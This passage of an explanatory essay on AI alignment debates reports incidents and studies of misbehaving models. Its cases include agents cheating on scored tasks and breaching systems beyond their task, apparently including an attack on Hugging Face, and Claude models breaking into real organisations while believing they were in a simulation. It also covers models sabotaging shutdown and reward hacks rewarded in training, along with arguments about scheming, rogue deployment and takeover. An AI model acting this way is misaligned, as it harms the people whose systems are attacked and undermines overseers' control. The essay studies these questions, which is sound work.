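times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is what one would expect of agents that prefer honest work and turn to cheating when it fails. Unfortunately, agents with no such preference could produce the same pattern. An agent that solves its task has no reason to go looking for a way to cheat, and OpenAI found that the chance of joining the message board rose the longer an agent worked.

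The company also looked at how the main model in the incident had learned to behave like this, and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the model and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, the agent was told to make a social media post show a particular time after it was saved, but the page had no control for setting the time. The agent found it had far more access to the machine than anyone had intended, and used that access to change the time.

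The agent with the social media post seems similar to the enchanted broom, because it met the literal requirement in a way its user probably would not have approved. It may have misread the task as allowing any available means. Training rewarded the result whether or not it had misread the task. After enough such rewards, an agent could learn to disregard limits even when it understands them.

OpenAI's strongest evidence for a milder interpretation comes from a test it designed after the incident, which measures how often agents compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, which encourage models to stay within bounds. If the instructions caused most of that fall, the agents gave considerable weight to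 a clear general limit, unlike o3 in METR's programming task. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The agents may also have behaved better because the new setting looked more closely supervised.

The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which ones we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and if there were at least 20,000, the 700 that misbehaved were under 4% of the total. But most of the others never found the message board, so they had no chance to join. Of the 533 agents active on it during the attack, over 90% took part. This second figure is more informative about what the agents cared about, because the first mostly reflects how rare the situation was. However, the agents on the board had already been drawn to a place full of advice on cheating.

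METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. The investigators found that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and warned that the result might be too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

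### Models that believed they were in a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told that everything around them was simulated and that they had no internet access. Both claims were false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests.

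For most of each run, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Their instructions were to attack the systems in the exercise, so given what their developers had told them, they were doing roughly what the developers had asked. This misunderstanding about the world is not evidence that a model knew what people wanted and didn't care.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. An internal research model eventually noticed that the system it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package and noted that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It never reconsidered,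 and fifteen real systems ran the package.

Mythos 5 had a false belief, but it adopted that belief when it would otherwise have had to abandon its task. How much weight a model gives a rule may affect how carefully it checks whether the rule applies. A model that gave more weight to avoiding harm to strangers might have looked for better evidence than a date. Anthropic seems to take a similar view, since it says the model went to lengths that were not ideal, whatever it believed.

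Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, is the hardest to excuse. In all four of its runs it came to recognise that it had reached a real company's systems, and this never led it to stop. Anthropic says that in two of these runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It later says that models which recognised a real system and carried on did so because they assumed this. That explanation covers all four runs, but Anthropic gives evidence for only two. In the other two, the model may have understood that the company was real and given that fact too little weight.

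Anthropic saw no sign in any run that a model was pursuing its own goal, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It counted six such runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. Very few of those runs may have presented the model with a real target, so, as with OpenAI's agents, this rate isn't the probability that a model will carry on when it meets one. Of the three models that did meet a real target, only the newest stopped when it recognised the target, and Anthropic cautions against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

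### Two readings of the same conduct

People who worry about AI risk can find the gap Bensinger described in these records. Models stated the rule, worked out what would happen if they broke it, and then broke it. Sometimes they also tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Before the incident, METR had studied leading companies' internal models and concluded that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

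OpenAI and Anthropic both partly favour a milder reading, that these are faults of training and testing. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents that drew them off course. The models usually behave well, and testers detected no cheating in more than 99% of o3's HCAST runs. Both companies have an obvious interest in this reading, but the models' conduct supports part of it.

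OpenAI's agents don't look much like a machine that maximises one fixed score. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help other agents to cheat. Others refused to take such risks. One spent a long time preparing an experiment on the scorer, then deleted it after concluding that it would endanger its own result for too little benefit. Across the group, the agents' aims seem to have included passing, helping the others and appearing to have followed the rules. This evidence is largely consistent with Barnett's claim that language models don't rigidly pursue one literal goal. His claim that they do what their users mean needs an exception for tasks where a score is at stake and honest work isn't succeeding.

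Blaming training doesn't answer MIRI's side, however, because inner alignment failure is itself a fault of training. Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI's predictions from its preferences, and argues that training it to predict well needn't give it the preferences its developers want. OpenAI's account of its own rewards is a concrete example, since the models learned what their developers wanted and were also rewarded for ignoring it. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks also shows little about how a model will behave on others, because the same model can cheat in under 1% of runs on one set and in every run on another.

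The milder reading is more persuasive if developers can find and correct such faults faster than new ones appear. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and the research model that stopped when it recognised a real target is a hopeful sign. But METR publicly described o3's cheating in June 2025, when developers already had a commercial reason to get rid of it. A year later, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any earlier public model.

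## Whether today's good behaviour predicts that of stronger systems

People who agree that language models understand requests and mostly comply still disagree about how much this tells us about the behaviour of an AI that could outwit its makers. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, wrote three comic dialogues about this disagreement, beginning with *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* in October 2023. Simplicia, the optimist, shows Doomimir, the pessimist, a transcript in which GPT-4 agrees to let her shut it down and adjust its goals. Davis gave the optimist a simpleton's name so that he could explore doubts about MIRI's case without staking his reputation on them.

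### The alien actress

Doomimir calls the transcript role-play. He imagines someone capturing an intelligent alien and forcing her to act in a play. She can learn her lines in English, but her character's obedience should not reassure a director who fears she will rebel after the show. Likewise, he argues, GPT-4 can produce an obedient assistant's words without sharing the assistant's attitude.

Simplicia answers that the actress had her own goals before she saw a script and learned her lines to avoid punishment, while a language model has no such history. It does useful work by continuing patterns of human reasoning. For example, a model connected to a robot responds to a spill by planning to find a sponge and bring it over. When the imitation fails and a model gets stuck repeating one phrase, it stops being useful but doesn't reveal a competent plan of its own.

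Simplicia supports this with a small network that learned addition modulo 59, which is arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. There are $59^2=3{,}481$ such problems, and training used 80% of them. The network could have given any of 59 answers to each of the remaining 696, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly was

$$59^{696}\approx 10^{1232}$$

Of the many functions that fit the training data, only one is correct addition, yet the network learned a real method for adding and got the unseen problems right. Simplicia concludes that we can't predict failure just by counting how many bad goals fit the training data. In the second dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (February 2024), Doomimir replies that arithmetic, unlike goodness, has a single consistent solution. He could have added that a network gains nothing by adding wrongly once the test is over,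 whereas an AI with its own goals might gain a great deal by no longer pretending to be good.

A commenter on the first dialogue thought Simplicia conceded too much by treating the actress as a possibility. The metaphor assumes a hidden agent inside GPT-4, and nobody has evidence of one. Models became far more intelligent between GPT-2 and GPT-4 without showing more signs of such an agent, and the commenter saw no reason to think a still better predictor would need one.

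One reply was that some prediction tasks reward initiative. For example, the best way to guess a password from a scrambled version of it might be to pay its owner $5. The commenter pointed out that a model in pretraining has to output the next token immediately and can't do something else first, which seems right. Someone else replied more convincingly that, although GPT-style methods wouldn't lead to agents, agents looked very profitable, so developers would probably build them by other means. Developers have since trained language models to pursue goals with tools. The objection is therefore a good argument against a secret alien in the 2023 model, but it gives little reason to rule out goals that later training might create.

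Another commenter complained that Simplicia's transcript only showed GPT-4 talking about shutdown, since she never tried to shut it down. The commenter thought a better experiment would run the model as an agent, let it discover that someone was about to turn it off, and see what it planned. The commenter expected such agents to pass but thought this hardly mattered, because they couldn't compete even with humans. The claim that they couldn't compete has not held up, as even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

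By late 2025 researchers had run a similar test, in which agents working through a list of tasks learned that their machine was about to shut down, and some sabotaged the shutdown. When the instructions explicitly told them to allow it, most models complied, but OpenAI's o3, two smaller OpenAI models and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes resisted. GPT-5, which is newer and stronger than o3, resisted only when that instruction was missing, and Claude models didn't resist in either case.

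Barnett forecast that models would stay about as corrigible as they were while becoming much better at pursuing goals. GPT-5 supports this forecast, but the models that defied a direct instruction are evidence against it. In these results, corrigibility seems to vary more between developers than with capability, which suggests that it depends a good deal on how a company trains its models.

### Rival aims, new situations and harder search

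Davis's characters argue about all three of VojtaKovarik's conditions for robust caring: no rival aims, correct generalization, and survival under much greater optimization pressure.

On rival aims, Doomimir says that training on ratings selects for whatever gets people to press the thumbs-up button. A network may need to model a nice person to do this well, but he sees no reason for that model to take control of the network, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't take control of your brain. Simplicia objects that he is again imagining an agent that has a model of a nice person, while a language model is itself the model.

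She asks what Doomimir's view predicts that anyone could test. He answers that a safe test may not exist, because a con man who repays $5 may only be hoping to borrow more. The AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi raises the same difficulty ("Why learning what people want differs from wanting it"). It also means no amount of good behaviour will change his mind. A later reviewer joked that if twice as many models acted nice, his probability that they were nice would double from 0% to 0%. But he claims that anyone who understood a model's internal workings would find thousands of wrongly learned goals, so a thorough inspection that found none should change his mind.

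Simplicia herself raises an example of a wrongly learned goal. A game-playing program was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and when testers moved the coin, the program kept running to the right. She points out that reaching the coin and running right were identical goals in training, and that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixes the problem. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted this failure, because developers may not get a second attempt with a powerful system.

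They also disagree about how much harm mistaken ratings do. Simplicia cites a network that learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. Spread evenly over ten digits, the random labels give each digit two, and the correct label gives the right digit a third, so it is still the most common. But if all twenty errors favoured the same wrong digit, the network would learn that digit instead. Human raters' errors often favour one kind of answer in this way, since raters tend to like flattery and confidence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that mistaken ratings do little harm, unless developers can find out how the raters are biased.

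In *The Standard Analogy* (June 2024), the third dialogue, Simplicia thinks developers are more like dog breeders than like natural selection, since breeders choose what to select for and can look at the results. Doomimir answers that breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got bullies that made their neighbours less productive. Davis has said that Simplicia comes closest to speaking for him in this dialogue. Breeding suits his case better than evolution does because breeders can test how each generation behaves in new conditions before breeding the next, although no breeder has had to test an animal cleverer than himself.

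Simplicia concedes the most on optimization pressure. She imagines that a servant who truly enjoyed taking her orders, and who had magical powers of mind control, might manipulate her into becoming bossier. She accepts that obedience breaks down somewhere between GPT-4 and the most powerful AI possible, but wants to know when, and in what kinds of system. She also doubts that people need anything so powerful, because a large number of obedient AIs with an IQ of 140 might be enough to help them through the danger.

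gallabytes had made a related point about scale in the 2023 exchange with Yudkowsky. Developers can usually test deep-learning methods on small models and then on a smooth range of larger ones. If safety at the largest scale needs methods that don't work on anything smaller, developers may have a problem. If the same methods work throughout, the engineering stays manageable. Another participant supplied the reply that MIRI's side would probably give, which is that the methods will break down once AIs make plans that people can't supervise.

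Both could be right, because stronger systems differ from today's in more than size. A developer can train ten models of increasing size and plot how often each one obeys. If none of the ten could get away with disobeying, the graph has no data from the situation that worries Doomimir, however smooth its line. gallabytes's argument works better for failures that already appear in weak models, such as chasing the wrong goal when the coin moves, than for failures that depend on an AI noticing that it can win.

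### Yudkowsky and Soares against Carlsmith

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training. In their view, such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligence could bring that world about. Yudkowsky has said that the book puts little weight on the old worry about an AI that shares all but one of our values. He thinks present methods are too crude to match our values that closely. He expects an AI's aims to look roughly right in familiar cases, but the outcomes it most prefers to be entirely different from the ones people want.

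They therefore think a chatbot's good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger system would behave. In their online supplement, they accept that today's AIs may only occasionally face situations radically unlike their training, but argue that a superintelligence would face them constantly because it would be smarter and have more options.

Carlsmith answered them in a 2025 essay, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, and he accepts that a world optimized very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be nearly worthless. But he doesn't think anyone should build an AI to run the world. He argues that developers need AIs that follow instructions without going rogue by, for example, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

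Whether an AI goes rogue depends, on his account, on how much it wants the power it would gain (ambition, $A$), how much it would mind a failed attempt ($F$), how averse it is to the methods involved (inhibition, $I$), and how content it is with its best legitimate option (satisfaction, $S$). As a rough sketch, if an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the AI makes it when

$$pA-(1-p)F-I>S$$

If $A=100$, $F=50$, $I=30$ and $S=10$, the AI rebels only if its chance of success is above 60%, even though it strongly wants power. Developers can make it safer by changing what it wants or by limiting its opportunities, which lowers $p$. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind a superintelligence that is almost sure to win and has so many routes to power that at least one will avoid its inhibitions. With $p=1$ and $I=0$, the condition becomes $A>S$, and one open-ended desire may be enough to make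 the AI rebel. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right about a superintelligence while Carlsmith is right about the AIs that come before it.

Carlsmith also thinks a rule about conduct can tolerate more error than a goal can. Suppose an AI has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If the AI uses the concept only to reject dishonest actions, it may still reject every lie that matters. He compares this to image classifiers, which recognize cats in new photographs even though their concept of a cat is odd enough that specially altered pictures can fool them. Asking a network for the most cat-like image possible would expose its errors much more.

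Carlsmith himself discusses the best reply. People will want AIs to pursue some long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and a rule against lying gets in the way. A capable AI has a reason to look for the nearest plan that the rule doesn't forbid. If one exists, schmonesty comes under the same pressure as any other imperfect target, because the AI is searching for cases that schmonesty misses. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, since developers can restrict their options and check more of their work, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs cleverer than people.

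He says there is no good argument that a small error in an AI's decision rules usually leads to a catastrophic grab for power. He is open to one, but it would have to explain why models generalize as well as they do. He also asks both sides to count evidence consistently. Anyone who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in 2023 should become somewhat less worried when later chatbots don't. That is fair, but the two changes needn't be the same size, since one success can't show that a method is safe in the way that one failure can show it is unreliable.

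By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares should become more hopeful if developers could show that the move from safe to dangerous situations need not be large. Carlsmith suggests increasing an AI's intelligence only while it has no way to go rogue, then testing it extensively at that level. A commenter on *The Standard Analogy* criticised Simplicia for listing progress in making AIs humanlike without explaining why it should matter to someone who thinks the danger lies elsewhere.

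### The case for alignment by default

The most optimistic of the later positions was a LessWrong post from November 2025. Its author was "fairly convinced" that AIs already follow their developers' intent and that existing methods will probably be enough. Models had become better at doing what developers wanted, even as developers applied more and more reinforcement learning. The author expected each well-behaved generation to help supervise and align the next.

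Much of the post reinterprets alarming experiments. In one, a model playing a stock trader under pressure from colleagues traded on inside information. The author thought it had reasonably inferred that its bosses wanted the trade. The rate of insider trading fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such conduct and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a detector that checked its internal activity for signs of lying. The rate of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working throughout. That is better than the result Baker and colleagues got by penalizing a model's written reasoning, so the choice of which signal to train against matters.

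One commenter replied that he had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read. ChatGPT made some up, and when he insisted on real ones, it made up more. Others called this a hallucination, but he thought the model had produced what would look good to him, as one would expect if training had rewarded looking good. Another commenter cited Anthropic's own figure that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to report such tasks. The instructions were clear here too, so the insider-trading result doesn't hold everywhere.

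The author's main argument about takeover was that AIs have read about the advantages of seizing power and often reveal misconduct in their written reasoning, but have never revealed a plan to take over. If they had such aims, some sign should have appeared by now. One commenter compared current models to a chess program that doesn't steer towards good endgames until it plays well enough to recognise them. These models are poor at long-term planning, so they would have little use for power even if their goals called for it. The author answered that a chess program that could talk would at least talk constantly about winning. This is a reasonable point against a secret plan in today's models, but it doesn't cover goals that form later, in systems that keep learning after release. The author agreed that nobody had been able to test such systems.

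The author changed their view only slightly because of the invented quotations, but later conceded that alignment would be hard if models kept generalizing badly and developers had to deal with every case separately. The following July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew the limits of their task ("Cases where models knew the instruction and broke it"), which looks like one of those cases.

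### Byrnes, and the growth of reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, grants that the optimists have a point about Claude seeming basically nice, but he doesn't expect the AIs that matter most to resemble Claude. He thinks language models will be replaced by AIs trained mainly by trial and reward, with the reward written in code, and that this will bring back the old problem of a badly specified goal.

 

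*Foom & Doom 2* describes an AI that would pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people, including its own programmers, live or die. Byrnes makes one exception, for a future conceptual breakthrough, so a convincing design for a safe reward function should change his mind, rather than more years of pleasant chatbots.

The best reply is that developers may never switch to another kind of AI, because language models already do much of the work people once expected of it. A language model can also supply the reward in place of hand-written code. That would bring ordinary human judgement back into the goal, but also the weaknesses that learned judges show when a system is optimised to satisfy them.

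Byrnes's essay also discusses an argument that an AI that cares about both results and its own conduct will, on reflection, come to care only about results. If so, Carlsmith's rules of conduct wouldn't last. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* found this the most persuasive argument there, but thought Byrnes had oversimplified Yudkowsky, who never clearly says that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes.

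Simplicia's optimism also depends on how much reinforcement learning developers use. In 2024 she argued that a little of it was safe because most of a model's ability came from copying human reasoning. It would be dangerous, she said, if the core abilities came directly from reinforcement learning. She also relied on a common penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. If the original gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the answer earns reward $r(y)$, the ideal result of training is

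$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Suppose a humanlike solution earns 0.5, and a strange trick that the original model would try once in a million attempts earns 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model still prefers the humanlike solution by about 7,000 to 1. With $\beta=0.02$, it prefers the trick by 72,000 to 1. Training has to stumble on the trick before it can reward it, but long training on tasks that software can score gives it many chances.

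Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models in this way, and some of the results look less human. Carlsmith mentions reasoning recorded by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research in experiments on scheming. In it, a model deciding whether to cheat repeats fragments such as "they parted illusions". He finds this creepy but isn't sure how to interpret it. He also notes that when models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing the task.

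One commenter on the November post suggested that people disagree about models' honesty because some mostly chat with them and others use them as coding agents, two uses that involve different training. This fits METR's explanation of o3's cheating, which was concentrated in scored tasks. Reinforcement learning seems to have moved models furthest from ordinary human conduct in the settings where developers used it most.

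Training with rewards may not have removed the human concepts that models learned from text. A participant in *Dialogue*, a LessWrong exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept, had once taken AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without any moral understanding. By 2025 the participant still thought this possible, but believed that the most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes alignment much easier. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, whereas today's agents start from human text. How far the optimistic case still applies to them depends on how much of their skill comes from that text and how much from the later rewards, and nobody has published a good way to measure this.
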